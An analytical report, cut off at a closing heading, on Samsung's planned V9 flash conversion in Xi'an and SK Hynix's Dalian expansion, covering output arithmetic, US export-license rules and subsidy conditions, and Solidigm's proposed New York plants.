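If the plant goes from V6 to V9 and keeps processing 40,000 wafers a month, it makes an extra 3.2 exabytes of flash a month, enough for about 32,000 drives of 100 terabytes each. To make the same total amount of storage with V6, it would need almost 98,000 wafers a month. An upgrade can therefore add a lot of supply without increasing wafer capacity. Whether US rules treat this as an expansion, an upgrade or neither is a separate legal question.

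The plant could also process far fewer wafers and still produce as much storage capacity as before. The break-even wafer count is the old count times the old density, divided by the new density. From V6 to V9, it is 40,000 × 6.96 ÷ 17, or about 16,400 wafers, 59% fewer than before. From V8 to V9, it is 27,200 wafers, 32% fewer. If a conversion cut the wafer count by 20%, the plant would still produce 95% more capacity with V9 than with V6, but only 18% more than with V8.

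The number of wafers the plant processes each month could plausibly fall by more than half if it gets no new etchers. V9 has 2.2 times as many layers to etch through as V6. If hole etching were the bottleneck and took the same time per layer, the existing machines could handle only about 17,900 wafers a month, and total memory output would rise by 9%. Most of the additional supply therefore depends on more or faster etchers, which are among the machines that need US licenses.

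The density figures are the least certain part of the calculation. Tan took the V6 figure from a commercial chip but the V8 figure from a test chip that Samsung presented at a conference, and expected the production version of V8 to exceed 14.5. The V9 figure of 17 is consistent with the test chip's density, since Samsung says V9 is about 1.5 times as dense as V8. If V8 reaches 14.5 in production, the same ratio gives nearly 22 for V9.

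The higher number has some support. Tom's Hardware gives a density of 28.5 for Samsung's four-bit flash. Storing four bits instead of three raises density by at most a third if the cells are the same size, so a three-bit version would have a density of at least 21. At 22, the plant would make about 7 exabytes a month, and the break-even point for upgrading from V6 would fall below 13,000 wafers. The table therefore probably understates the benefit of replacing V6. The gain from V8 to V9 hardly changes, because both densities go up together.

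V9 has only 21% more layers than V8 but is 50% denser, so much of the gain must come from fitting more into each layer. Samsung attributes this to smaller cells. Tan notes that Samsung also moved the control circuits underneath the memory cells between V6 and V8, which freed up space on the chip.

In the first months, yield could matter as much as the number of layers. According to 凤凰网, the previous generation's yield was just over 80%. If yields were 82% for V8 and 91% for V9, the gain from switching between them would be 63% instead of 47%. But a newly converted line usually starts with a lower yield than an established one. If V6 chips have a yield of 90%, the V9 line needs a yield of 37% to match the V6 output from the same number of wafers.

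A line also loses output while it is being upgraded. If a line that processes 10,000 V6 wafers a month stood idle for six months, it would lose 3.3 exabytes of output. If it then made 8,000 V9 wafers a month, it would produce about 0.5 exabytes a month more than before, so it would need just over six months to make up the loss. A line already making V8 would need almost three years. Samsung therefore has good reason to convert its remaining V6 lines in Xi'an before its V8 lines.

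## Do US export rules allow the upgrades?

BIS's stated policy is to refuse licenses for the upgrades, but no regulation stops it from making exceptions. US law generally keeps individual export licenses confidential, so outsiders know much less about what BIS has approved than about its policy.

### The thresholds of October 2022

BIS introduced the controls in October 2022. Some apply to particular types of machine, but the most important one for the Korean-owned plants depends on the shipment's destination. A supplier needs a license for anything under US export jurisdiction, even a spare part, if it knows that a plant in China will use the item to make chips that meet a certain threshold. The threshold is 128 layers or more for flash, and was originally a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less for DRAM. The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in the densest part of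 the chip.

All three Korean-owned plants are at or past these thresholds. Samsung's V6 has exactly 128 layers, so the rule covers even the old lines in Xi'an. Dalian makes 192-layer chips, and the 1z generation of DRAM at Wuxi has a half-pitch of about 16 nanometers. A plant without permission could not replace a worn-out American part, so the controls affect daily operation as well as upgrades. BIS said in 2022 that it would normally refuse licenses for Chinese-owned plants past the thresholds, but would consider plants owned by companies from allied countries case by case.

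BIS has since changed the DRAM test twice, during a series of new chip rules described in Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The first change, in December 2024, replaced the half-pitch with two measurements of the chip itself, the area of a memory cell and the bit density. This restated the old test in terms that are easier to check. A DRAM cell usually has the area of six squares whose sides are one half-pitch long. At 18 nanometers that is 6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometers, or about 0.0019 square micrometers, which is the cell-area limit BIS chose.

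In January 2025 BIS raised the limit to 0.0026 square micrometers, equivalent to a half-pitch of about 21 nanometers, so the rule now covers somewhat older chips. DRAM also counts as advanced if it holds more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter, or if a chip has more than 3,000 of the vertical connections used in HBM. The original threshold already covered Wuxi's chips, so the changes matter more for Chinese manufacturers such as CXMT. The flash threshold is still 128 layers.

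### From waivers to validated end users

Within days of announcing the controls, BIS gave both Korean companies a one-year waiver so that they could keep supplying their Chinese plants, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole, Plans to Delist Samsung, SK Hynix* (2025). BIS then replaced the waiver with a more durable arrangement, which it said it had worked out with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting the chip supply.

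The new arrangement used the validated end user (VEU) program, which dates from 2007. Once the US government has vetted a company's plant, suppliers can ship approved items there without applying for a license each time. A committee from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce departments, among others, decides which companies qualify. Samsung's plant in Xi'an had been in the program since 2013 and SK Hynix's in Wuxi since 2010, but only for a limited set of items.

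The October 2023 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023), widened both companies' entries to cover everything under US export jurisdiction except EUV equipment and its parts, software and technology. Samsung's Xi'an plant could receive whatever it needed to develop or produce NAND, and SK Hynix's Wuxi plant could receive whatever it needed for DRAM. The entries set no expiry date and no limit on the number of layers or machines.

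BIS's 2023 rule also exempted both plants from the 2022 controls on advanced chip plants. Those controls are in part 744 of the export regulations, and a plant may use VEU items only for civil purposes and not for any activity that part 744 restricts. Without the exemption, the wider entries would have been useless for the chips the companies wanted to make.

Dalian's position was less clear. The 2023 rule amended only the Wuxi entry, although Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, writes that the change let SK Hynix bring American equipment into its Chinese plants indefinitely. Dalian had a separate entry under its old name, Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), because SK Hynix took control of the plant at the end of 2021 but did not complete the purchase until March 2025. *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (AsiaOne,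 2026) recounts that Washington initially exempted foreign-owned plants from the restrictions, so Dalian probably had some permission. The 2023 rule does not show that this permission was as broad as Xi'an's.

### The revocation and the annual licenses

On August 29, 2025, BIS announced the end of VEU status for foreign-owned chip plants in China in a press release titled *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs*. It called the status a "Biden-era loophole" that put American companies at a disadvantage, since no US-owned plant in China could import equipment without licenses. The bureau said it would approve licenses for the former VEUs to operate their existing plants, but that it "does not intend to grant licenses to expand capacity or upgrade technology". BIS repeated this position to Reuters in October 2026.

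BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), the regulation that carried out the decision, removes Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian from the VEU list effective December 31, 2025, 120 days after publication. The policy on upgrades appears only in the press release, which doesn't define "expand" or "upgrade". BIS could therefore start licensing upgrades, and later stop, without amending any regulation.

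The bureau expected the change to produce 1,000 more license applications a year. It estimated 29.7 minutes of paperwork per application, or 495 hours in total, but that figure leaves out the much greater burden of waiting for an answer. The license requirement covers controlled items from the plants' parent companies as well as from outside suppliers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. Samsung therefore can't avoid the requirement by sending used American etchers from Korea to Xi'an.

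The US government chose to approve shipments yearly instead of one by one. Reuters' *US clears Samsung, SK Hynix chip tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025) cites two unnamed sources who said both companies had received a license for 2026. The news came on December 30, the day before their VEU status ended.

The annual licenses allow suppliers to ship certain equipment and technology in limited quantities, according to AsiaOne. The lists of permitted items are not public. A limit on quantity can directly prevent expansion, because a plant needs more machines to process more wafers. It does less to prevent upgrades, since a plant may be able to make chips with more layers using the same number of machines. BIS could also restrict the type or performance of each machine, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether it does.

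The licenses for 2026 expire at the end of December. In early November, Nam reported that SK Hynix was still negotiating its permits for 2027. These talks concern equipment to maintain the Dalian plant and are separate from the company's request for tools to fill an empty cleanroom there. On December 4, a source quoted in Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) said that Washington had still not granted licenses for the additional equipment. This does not show what will happen to the maintenance license. The approvals for 2026 also became known at the last moment, so the lack of news in early December is not in itself a bad sign.

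Samsung depends at least as much on the 2027 license, because most of its planned increase in V9 output falls in that year. Any American tools in the delivery reportedly due in Xi'an around February would need a license valid in 2027.

### How can the companies upgrade anyway?

Samsung told Reuters that the work was an upgrade that complied with US export rules, and denied that it was expanding capacity. But BIS says it does not intend to license capacity expansions or upgrades. Samsung may be using equipment that needs no new license, or BIS may have approved the work despite its general policy.

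Samsung could have brought in the tools before the deadline. US rules allowed it to import everything V9 requires for more than two years, until the end of 2025, and it had four months' notice that this would end. It also had a motive, because TrendForce had relayed a report at the start of 2025 that it planned a 286-layer line in Xi'an. The revocation does not require companies to remove machines or to stop using them for newer chips. How many V9 tools Samsung imported in time is a matter of conjecture.

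Machines already making older flash could also do some of the work. The table shows how many wafers of older flash Samsung would have to give up each month to free enough etchers for V9, assuming, as in the previous section's estimate, that etching takes the same time per layer.

| Monthly V9 output | V6 wafers given up | V8 wafers given up |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 11,200 | 6,100 |
| 40,000 | 89,400 | 48,500 |

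The December 2026 target is thus small enough for Samsung to meet with existing machines, provided that they can etch the deeper holes. The target for the end of 2027 would mean a large drop in the number of wafers. 赵 reports that Samsung has also decided to buy more etchers. Refitting the old ones may not avoid the licensing problem, because parts for American machines are usually under US jurisdiction too. Reusing equipment is normal in the industry and very likely in Xi'an, but it can't account for everything in the reported plan.

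The additional etchers don't have to be American, since Japanese and Chinese companies make them too. But the Korean companies were reportedly still testing Chinese tools in the summer of 2026, far from using them to make 40,000 wafers a month. No account of the upgrade identifies the supplier of the new etchers.

A machine made outside the US can still fall under US rules if it contains enough American parts or if its maker used certain American technology to produce it. According to Cleary Trade Watch, BIS added to the rules on such foreign-made products in December 2024. BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands from the new equipment rule, but Japan has had its own licensing requirement for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. The companies' statements also suggest that the upgrades involve some US-controlled items, since otherwise the companies would have had less reason to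 consult Washington so closely.

The evidence of a special permission is more direct for SK Hynix, which has reportedly been approved to make chips of up to 240 layers in Dalian. According to 金融界, Reuters's only source for the approval also said the company might ask for permission to do research there on chips with more than 300 layers. If the source is right, Washington has accepted an increase from the 192 layers that Dalian makes now, which most people would call an upgrade.

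The US has considered such a limit before. In February 2023 Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, said the US would probably cap the level that Korean chipmakers could reach in China. The VEU entry for Xi'an later that year contained no cap, but BIS could put one in an individual license. Five of Dalian's 48-layer decks would also total 240 layers, although that may be a coincidence.

It's unclear when Washington granted the permission or which tools it covers. Permission to make a 240-layer chip is of little use without a license for the machines needed to make it. It also would not allow more than 240 layers, although SK Hynix's reported goal is 240 or more. For Samsung, the published accounts mention neither a layer limit nor a specific permission for V9.

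BIS and the companies may also disagree about what counts as operating an existing plant. A chipmaker has to replace machines that wear out, and the toolmaker's current model is often more capable than the old one. BIS could approve the new machine as part of operating the plant, even if the plant then used it to make newer chips. Samsung's emphasis on not adding capacity or buildings would fit this interpretation, but BIS has not said it accepts it.

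SK Hynix has openly made a similar argument. According to Nam, the company says Washington should allow new equipment in Dalian because the cleanroom already exists and it would not be building a new facility. So far this has not persuaded the Commerce Department. In late October Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of BIS, told the company that the US did not want to send more American tools to China for upgrades or expansion, according to AsiaOne. However, the department had not formally refused the license.

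The evidence supports different explanations for the two companies. Samsung can probably start making V9 with equipment it already has, either older machines or new ones it bought while it was a VEU. Its plans for 2027 are harder to explain without new licenses or many non-American tools. SK Hynix may have permission for 240 layers, but it lacks approval for the extra machines it wants. BIS may also have approved more for both companies than its public statement suggests.

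### Other permissions

US subsidies also limit what Samsung and SK Hynix can do in China. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 funds chip factories in the US, and companies that accept the money may not materially expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. In December 2024 the Commerce Department finalized awards of up to $4.75 billion to Samsung for its factories in Texas and up to $458 million to SK Hynix for its packaging plant in Indiana. The restriction also applies to a recipient's affiliates, so it covers the plants in Xi'an, Dalian and Wuxi.

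It is unlikely to stop Samsung's upgrade, though. Under a 2023 Commerce Department rule, an expansion is material if it adds a cleanroom, production line or other physical space that raises a plant's capacity by more than 5%. The department measures capacity in wafers and wrote the rule to allow ordinary equipment upgrades. A plant that converted from V6 to V9 could therefore more than double its storage output without coming near the 5% limit.

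Dalian is a harder case because the new machines might count as an additional production line, even though SK Hynix wants to put them in an existing, empty cleanroom. A company that breaks the condition may have to repay its entire award. The federal tax credit for chip factories has a similar restriction on expansion in China. AsiaOne reports that SK Hynix would also need the Treasury Department to waive limits on outbound investment before it could buy the machines for Dalian.

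South Korea also controls exports of the technology. Its law on industrial secrets protects a list of "national core technologies", which includes the design and manufacturing processes for DRAM and stacked flash. A company that developed such a technology with government research money needs the government's approval before taking it abroad, even to its own plant. If the company used only its own money, it has to notify the government, which can block the transfer on national security grounds.

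Samsung went through this process before it built the Xi'an plant, and the government gave its approval in early 2012. Making V9 there means transferring a much newer manufacturing process, including the settings and sequence of steps that Samsung's engineers worked out in Korea. Samsung's statement to Reuters referred only to US export rules, so it doesn't show whether the company has cleared V9 with Seoul. The government has an interest in keeping the most advanced production at home, but also in keeping the Xi'an plant competitive, because it makes more than a third of Samsung's flash.

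Congress may tighten the equipment rules further. In April 2026 lawmakers introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware). The bill would press allied countries, especially the Netherlands and Japan, to adopt US-style restrictions on chipmaking equipment that China can't yet make. If they didn't do so in time, the US would extend its own controls to their companies' products. The bill, which is still pending, mainly targets Chinese chipmakers. Its effect on Korean-owned plants would depend on the exemptions in the final text. Without an exemption, Samsung and SK Hynix could find it harder to use Japanese machines in place of American ones.

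## What is Samsung changing in Xi'an?

Samsung has made flash memory in Xi'an since 2014, in two buildings called X1 and X2. X2 began with an August 2017 agreement with the provincial government, according to Jeong's *Samsung Electronics Begins Equipment Installation for Phase 2 of Xi'an Plant 2*. Samsung finished the building's $7 billion first phase in March 2020 and then spent another $8 billion on a second. According to Woo's *Samsung Electronics Nears Full Operation of Xi'an Plant 2 in China*, the second phase would bring X2 to 130,000 wafers a month by mid-2021, on top of X1's 120,000.

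News reports have for years put Xi'an's share of Samsung's flash output at 40%, but the figure hasn't always covered the whole site. In 2021 Jeong gave 40% as the share of X2 alone, whereas Woo put both buildings together at about half. They can't both be right, since Jeong's figure implies that Samsung made 325,000 flash wafers a month worldwide and Woo's implies 500,000. Reuters's sources were still using 40% for the whole site in October 2026. TrendForce's estimate of 30–35% is for 2025 specifically and is probably a better guide.

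Reports of Samsung's investment in Xi'an are also hard to reconcile. TrendForce's *Memory Giants’ China Investments Soar in 2025* (2026) cites Samsung's business report as showing that the company invested 465.4 billion won (about $330 million) there in 2025, up 67.5% from 277.8 billion in 2024. The article, which draws on the Seoul Economic Daily, adds that Samsung invested 698.4 billion won in 2019, then largely held back from 2020 to 2023. But Jeong reported in *Samsung Expands Zhongxian 2 Plant in China* that about 4 trillion won went into X2 in the first half of 2021 alone.

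The figures from the filings may therefore cover only one kind of spending, such as equipment the parent company transfers to its Chinese subsidiary. They are decent evidence that investment rose in 2025, but not of how much the conversion costs. The subsidiary could probably afford to spend more, since it had revenue of about 8.64 trillion won and a net profit of 1.11 trillion won in 2025.

### From V6 to V9

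Samsung started converting V6 lines in Xi'an to V8 in 2023. By early 2025 it had also decided on a small V9 line of 2,000 to 5,000 wafers a month, to be ready in the second half of that year, according to TrendForce's *Samsung’s Xi’an Plant Set to Upgrade to 286-Layer NAND* (2025). 赵 reports that Samsung began investing in the V9 conversion at X2 in the first half of 2026, so the plan seems to have slipped by about a year.

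Samsung finished investing in the move from V6 to V8 NAND on March 30, 2026, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Begins V9 NAND Cleanroom Build-Out in Xi'an* (2026). By May it had started building cleanrooms for V9. It planned to finish the V9 investment within the year and reach full-scale output in 2027, running V8 and V9 side by side in the meantime.

Samsung is moving on so quickly partly because demand for older flash is weakening. The 128-layer chips go mostly into cheaper products. 凤凰网 cites a TrendForce forecast that demand for flash will fall by 12% in 2027 for PC drives and rise by 55% for enterprise drives. Enterprise drives also sell for more. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that a one-terabyte enterprise drive costs about 2,500 yuan ($375), compared with less than 1,000 yuan for a consumer version.

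Samsung already uses V9 in the PM1763, a data-center SSD that it began mass-producing in July 2026. The drive holds up to 16 terabytes and reads and writes large files about twice as fast as its predecessor. Samsung designed it to work with liquid cooling, which many AI servers now need (강, 2026, *삼성전자, 차세대 AIDC 특화 'SSD' 양산···메모리 포트폴리오 강화*). More V9 from Xi'an would let Samsung make more of these drives without taking wafers from its Korean plants.

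### Monami and the November report

金融界 reports that Samsung's internal name for the V9 conversion is "Monami". The name came from the Reuters source who gave the October timetable of 5,000 wafers a month, rising to 40,000.

A month later, on November 24, the Seoul Economic Daily published higher numbers, citing industry sources. It reported that Samsung would raise V9 capacity at X2 from about 10,000 wafers a month to about 50,000 within a year (as cited in Dosi, 2026, *Samsung potrebbe quintuplicare le V NAND V9 in Cina entro il 2027*). BusinessKorea published a similar account the same day and put the eventual total for both buildings, including X1's V8 production, at about 100,000 wafers a month, or a third of Samsung's flash capacity worldwide.

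凤凰网, citing the Seoul newspaper, reports that Samsung would convert 20–30% of the V6 lines and build a new line in an empty cleanroom at X2. It also reports that Samsung began sending production engineers to Xi'an in November from two of its Korean sites, Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek. Pyeongtaek already makes V9, so some of these engineers have probably run the process before.

| Reported in | V9 wafers a month in Xi'an | Timing |
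|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (TrendForce) | 2,000–5,000 | Line ready in the second half of 2025 |
| August 2026 (赵) | 40,000–50,000 | Conversion from the first half of 2026, extra etchers in the second half of 2027 |
| October 2026 (金融界) | 5,000, rising to 40,000 | December 2026 and December 2027 |
| November 2026 (凤凰网) | 10,000, rising to 50,000 | November 2026 and November 2027 |

The October and November numbers could describe the same project if one set measures installed capacity and the other actual output. A newly equipped line usually processes fewer wafers than its machines could handle, because engineers are still adjusting them. Samsung could have capacity for 10,000 wafers but process 5,000, and a year later have capacity for 50,000 but process 40,000. Otherwise, Samsung was at twice its December target a month early, which is possible but would be surprising for a project that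 had already been delayed. The August range includes both final figures.

A short Chinese item, 界面's *三星电子据悉拟扩大西安工厂先进NAND闪存产能，供应AI数据中心* (2026), makes clear that the increase from 10,000 to 50,000 wafers a month is for V9 only. Global Times gives it as the output of the whole X2 building, which is much less plausible because X2 also has V6 lines and had room for 130,000 wafers a month in 2021.

The reports also differ on whether Xi'an still makes V6. In March, TrendForce relayed a report that Samsung was phasing it out, and by May industry observers described it as winding down. Yet in November Samsung still had V6 lines to convert at X2. The most likely explanation is that the conversion finished in March was mainly at X1, which now makes V8, and that some V6 equipment at X2 is either still running or idle. None of the accounts gives the current output of V6, which matters for Samsung's claim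 about capacity.

### Electroplating or etching?

Global Times reports that Samsung will install additional "electroplating equipment" in Xi'an, and 凤凰网 uses the equivalent Chinese term. Electroplating deposits metal on a wafer in a liquid bath, and chipmakers use it mainly for copper wiring. They don't use it to build the stack or make the channel holes, and they deposit the tungsten in the word lines from a gas. Samsung may well need some electroplating tools, but they would not be the main purchase for a fivefold increase in V9.

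"Electroplating" may be a mistranslation of "deposition". The Korean word for deposition is *jeungchak*, and some Chinese terms for the process contain the character for "plating". Deposition would also fit well with 赵's account, taken from the technology news service ZDNet, which mentions extra etchers. It is therefore safer to assume that Samsung is buying etching and deposition tools.

### Is Samsung expanding capacity?

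A month before the Korean reports, Samsung denied that it was expanding capacity or building new facilities, so it was not responding to the figure of 50,000 wafers. Readers can still check the denial against both sets of numbers.

Samsung can make more V9 without processing more wafers in total if it cuts V6 output by the same amount. The November plan adds 40,000 V9 wafers a month. If that increase came from converting only 20–30% of the V6 lines, X2 would have to be processing between 133,000 and 200,000 V6 wafers a month now. Even the lower number is more than the whole building could handle in 2021. The smaller increase in the October report, 35,000 wafers, would require 117,000 to 175,000, which is hardly more plausible when Samsung is winding down V6.

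So Samsung's claim holds only if it also shuts down many of the V6 lines it doesn't convert. The total of 100,000 wafers for the site suggests that it will. X2's V9 would take up half of that, leaving 50,000 for X1's V8 and any remaining V6. If X1's output stays the same and no V6 remains, the site's total will stay the same if X2 makes about 40,000 wafers of V6 today, and rise if it makes fewer.

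Compared with 2021, Xi'an would be much smaller by this measure, at 100,000 wafers a month instead of 250,000. Much of the drop may simply be due to the longer process. Suppose that all the wafers in 2021 were V6, and that etching takes the same time per layer for every generation:

- In 2021 the plant etched 250,000 × 128 layers, or 32 million wafer-layers a month.
- With 50,000 wafers each of V8 and V9, it would etch 50,000 × (236 + 286), or 26.1 million.

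Etching would thus fall by only 18%, although the number of wafers would fall by 60%. The comparison is rough because some lines in 2021 probably made older chips with fewer layers. But it shows how Samsung could reasonably regard the project as using the plant's existing capacity for a different chip.

The claim about new facilities is true if "facilities" means buildings, because X2 and the empty cleanroom that the Seoul newspaper describes already exist. The May report that Samsung was constructing cleanrooms for V9 doesn't necessarily contradict this, since Samsung could have been fitting out unused space inside X2.

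A new production line is harder to reconcile with the statement. Even if X2's V6 lines could still process 130,000 wafers a month, converting 20–30% of them would yield only about 12,000 to 17,000 V9 wafers a month, on the same assumption about etching, so most of the planned increase would have to come from additional equipment. A new line in an empty cleanroom could also exceed the 5% limit in the conditions of Samsung's US subsidy.

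Samsung's statement is best understood as being about wafers and buildings, not the amount of storage, which will clearly grow. Whether it is true for wafers depends on how much V6 production Samsung retires.

### How far is Xi'an behind Korea?

Samsung began mass-producing three-bit V9 chips in April 2024 and a four-bit version that September (Samsung, 2024). If Xi'an reaches its first target in December 2026, it will be about two years and eight months behind the start of three-bit production. For a while, though, it will make the most advanced flash that Samsung sells.

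The next generation, V10, has more than 400 layers. Samsung showed a prototype in August 2026 at FMS, a memory industry conference in the US. *삼성전자, 400단 넘은 10세대 V낸드 공개* (권, 2026) reports that V10's bit density is at least 58% higher than V9's. At equal yields, about 25,000 wafers of V10 would hold as much data as the 40,000 wafers of V9 that Samsung wants from Xi'an. V10 also transfers data at least 33% faster, at 4.8 gigabits per second or more on each connection, and uses at least 25% less power. Samsung plans to use it in SSDs of up to 128 terabytes.

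V10 would be a bigger change for a plant than V9. Samsung builds V10's memory cells in three stacks instead of two. It also makes the control circuits on a separate wafer and bonds the two wafers together, a method on which YMTC holds important patents. Using separate wafers lets Samsung optimize the cells and the circuits independently, but a plant that makes V10 needs bonding equipment, a supply of circuit wafers, and tools for a third stack.

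Samsung intends to make V10 in Korea first, but production there is also behind schedule. In early 2025 the Korean press expected production at Pyeongtaek to begin in the second half of that year. Samsung later planned to set up the line in the first half of 2026 and start mass production in the second half, but by May 2026 it had not yet ordered much equipment, according to TrendForce. Further delays to V10 would keep Xi'an level with Samsung's best production lines for longer. If V10 goes into mass production in 2027, Xi'an will be a generation behind again before it has finished converting to V9.

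## What does SK Hynix want to do in Dalian, and why does a New York project depend on it?

SK Hynix plans to make chips with more layers at its flash plant in Dalian, much as Samsung is doing in Xi'an. It also plans to put machines into a mostly empty building on the site so the plant can process more wafers. The dispute with Washington in the fall of 2026 was mainly about the empty building, though news reports often merge the two plans. SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm offered to build flash plants in New York State if the US licensed the machines. By early December it still had no license, and it gave up the New York site.

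### How SK Hynix acquired the plant

In October 2020 SK Hynix agreed to buy Intel's NAND business for $9 billion, including the Dalian plant, which Intel had opened in 2010 and later converted to make flash memory. SK Hynix had long operated in China and had invested more than $20 billion there by 2020, according to a company press release. In January 2021 it signed an agreement with the city of Dalian, which promised to help with the transfer, as Kim reported in *SK Hynix Signs MOU with Dalian City, China*.

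SK Hynix took over the factory and formed Solidigm at the end of 2021, but the plant ran on Intel's technology. Intel kept the rights to the chip designs and the manufacturing process until SK Hynix made the final payment in March 2025.

The Dalian plant is the only factory that makes Solidigm's 192-layer flash, according to TechSpot's *SK hynix reportedly offers to build a NAND fab in the US* (2026). SK Hynix can't simply move production to Korea, because its own flash uses charge traps and Solidigm's uses floating gates. If the US stopped licensing spare parts for Dalian, Solidigm would have no other source for that flash. 권 cites this uncertainty as a reason to spread production across more countries.

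The plant also makes a large share of SK Hynix's flash memory. TrendForce relayed a Seoul Economic Daily report in August 2026 that put the plant's capacity at 100,000 wafers a month, or 1.2 million a year. The research firm Omdia expects SK Hynix and Solidigm together to process 2.79 million NAND wafers in 2026, according to 권. At full capacity, Dalian would account for about 43% of that total. This is close to TrendForce's estimate of 35–40% for 2026, while the 20% in Evertiq's 2025 account now looks too low.

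SK Hynix seems to have spent little on Dalian in 2025. According to the Korean press report from March 2026, about 90% of the 2025 equipment transactions for its Chinese plants were for Wuxi, which leaves at most a tenth for Dalian. Solidigm resumed investment there in the first half of 2026.

### More layers or more wafers?

The first plan, to move from 192 layers to 240 or more, could exceed the reported permission, which covers up to 240. According to 凤凰网, the company may seek approval for research in Dalian on chips with more than 300 layers, and that research would help it prepare for possible production in the US.

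It's unclear which chip SK Hynix plans to make. In July, TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Revives Dalian Plant 2 Expansion in 2H26* (2026) mentioned new "V8" capacity. SK Hynix uses that name for its own 238-layer charge-trap chip, which is unrelated to Samsung's V8 and would fit just under a 240-layer limit. But in August, Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix to expand production capacity in China* reported that the new building would make floating-gate flash. According to TechSpot, Solidigm executive Avi Shetty also said at the 2026 Computex trade show that the company planned two more generations of floating-gate chips, though Solidigm's public plans don't establish where it would make them.

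The second plan concerns a building that SK Hynix calls Mod B and others call Fab 2 or Plant 2. Construction began in May 2022, five months before the US introduced its export controls, and then the memory market slumped. In the spring of 2023, a Korean outlet reported that SK Hynix was delaying the project and considering a sale. The company denied that it was considering a sale and said it would finish construction as planned, according to Che in *South Korean chip maker SK Hynix denies reports*.

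SK Hynix says it completed Mod B in 2023, but the Korean reports from the summer of 2026 describe the building as only recently finished. The company may have put up the building in 2023 and added the power, gas and water systems later. Some tools are already inside, but much of the floor is still free.

According to the August reports, Mod B would have a capacity of about 50,000 wafers a month, which would raise Dalian's total by half. Equipment was to start arriving in November, with mass production in the first half of 2027. Omdia apparently expected much less. According to 권, it forecast that SK Hynix's NAND output would grow by only 75,000 wafers in all of 2027, a number that a fully equipped Mod B could process in six weeks. Cuts at other plants could explain part of the difference.

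The two plans would have different effects on output. Suppose that SK Hynix reaches 240 layers by adding a fifth deck, that the amount of data per wafer rises in line with the layers, and that the tools that build the decks limit production:

| Plan | Wafers a month | Storage output (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 192 layers in the existing building, as now | 100,000 | 100 |
| 240 layers there, with no extra tools | 80,000 | 100 |
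| 240 layers there, with enough extra tools to keep the wafer count | 100,000 | 125 |
| 192 layers in both buildings | 150,000 | 150 |
| 240 layers in both buildings, with enough tools to keep the wafer count | 150,000 | 188 |

With its existing machines, the plant would not increase its output by adding a fifth deck, because each wafer would hold 25% more memory but the plant would make 20% fewer wafers. It could still save money, since it would need fewer wafers and do the remaining steps less often. The result would be better if Solidigm also made the cells smaller, or if SK Hynix switched to its 238-layer chip, which has only two decks. But permission to make 240-layer chips is worth much more with additional machines than without them.

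### The New York offer

Solidigm was considering a plant in the US so that it would no longer depend entirely on China, and because the Trump administration was pressing SK Hynix to manufacture more in America. *Solidigm weighs first US NAND fab, explores upstate New York* (Wang, 2026) reported that upstate New York was a leading candidate by mid-September 2026. SK Hynix was also in talks to lease part of Intel's planned chip factory in Ohio.

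In mid-October, Reuters reported that SK Hynix had made its US investment conditional on getting more American equipment for Dalian. Two weeks later, *SK Hynix's Solidigm ties US$45B US NAND fab to Washington nod* (Chen, 2026) put the proposed investment at $45 billion. The money would pay for two NAND plants in Marcy, near Utica, and the total could eventually reach about $100 billion.

Solidigm argued that extra production in Dalian would help pay for the American plants. Mod B already had a building and could start producing years before a new factory. Solidigm also had buyers for every drive it made.

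By a rough calculation, Mod B's output would sell for about $33 billion a year. In 2023 Intel presented a version of the 192-layer chip that stored five bits per cell and held 23.3 gigabits per square millimeter. With four bits per cell, the density would be about 18.6. If the wafer area and 90% yield are the same as in the earlier comparison of Samsung's chips, each wafer holds 70,700 × 18.6 × 0.9 ÷ 8, or about 148,000 gigabytes. Mod B's 50,000 wafers a month would then provide 89 exabytes a year. The sales estimate uses $375 per terabyte, the enterprise-drive price that Zhang Xiaorong gave Global Times.

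Actual revenue would be lower because cloud companies negotiate discounts, a drive's price also covers its controller and other parts, and TrendForce expects flash prices to fall in 2027. Half of that amount would still be about $17 billion a year before costs.

SK Hynix could probably have paid for the New York plants without Dalian. Its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was worth more than $50 billion, but it had other uses for the money. In August it committed 54.3 trillion won (about $40 billion) to new plants in Yongin and Cheongju, according to 권, and a Korea Times headline in late October reported that it had pledged to return $75 billion to shareholders. The company may have wanted Solidigm to cover its own costs, but the link between Dalian and New York also looks like a bargaining position, because Washington wanted an American factory and SK Hynix wanted licenses.

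### The halted share sale

Solidigm had also considered raising money on the US stock market, possibly as early as 2027. According to 권, reports valued the company at up to $150 billion and estimated that it could raise about $15 billion, a third of the cost of the two plants. At that valuation, SK Hynix would have sold only about a tenth of Solidigm and kept control.

The plan was unpopular in South Korea, where investors often object when a listed company sells shares in a subsidiary. They own the subsidiary through the parent, so a sale to outsiders reduces their claim on its profits, and the parent's shares may lose value. South Korean authorities also raised concerns about shareholders' interests, Reuters reported.

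On October 23 SK Hynix said it had halted its review of the listing because of market conditions and share prices. Its shares held up that day while other AI stocks fell, according to another Korea Times headline, which suggests investors were relieved. Without the share sale, revenue from Dalian became more important to Solidigm's plans for New York.

### The license dispute

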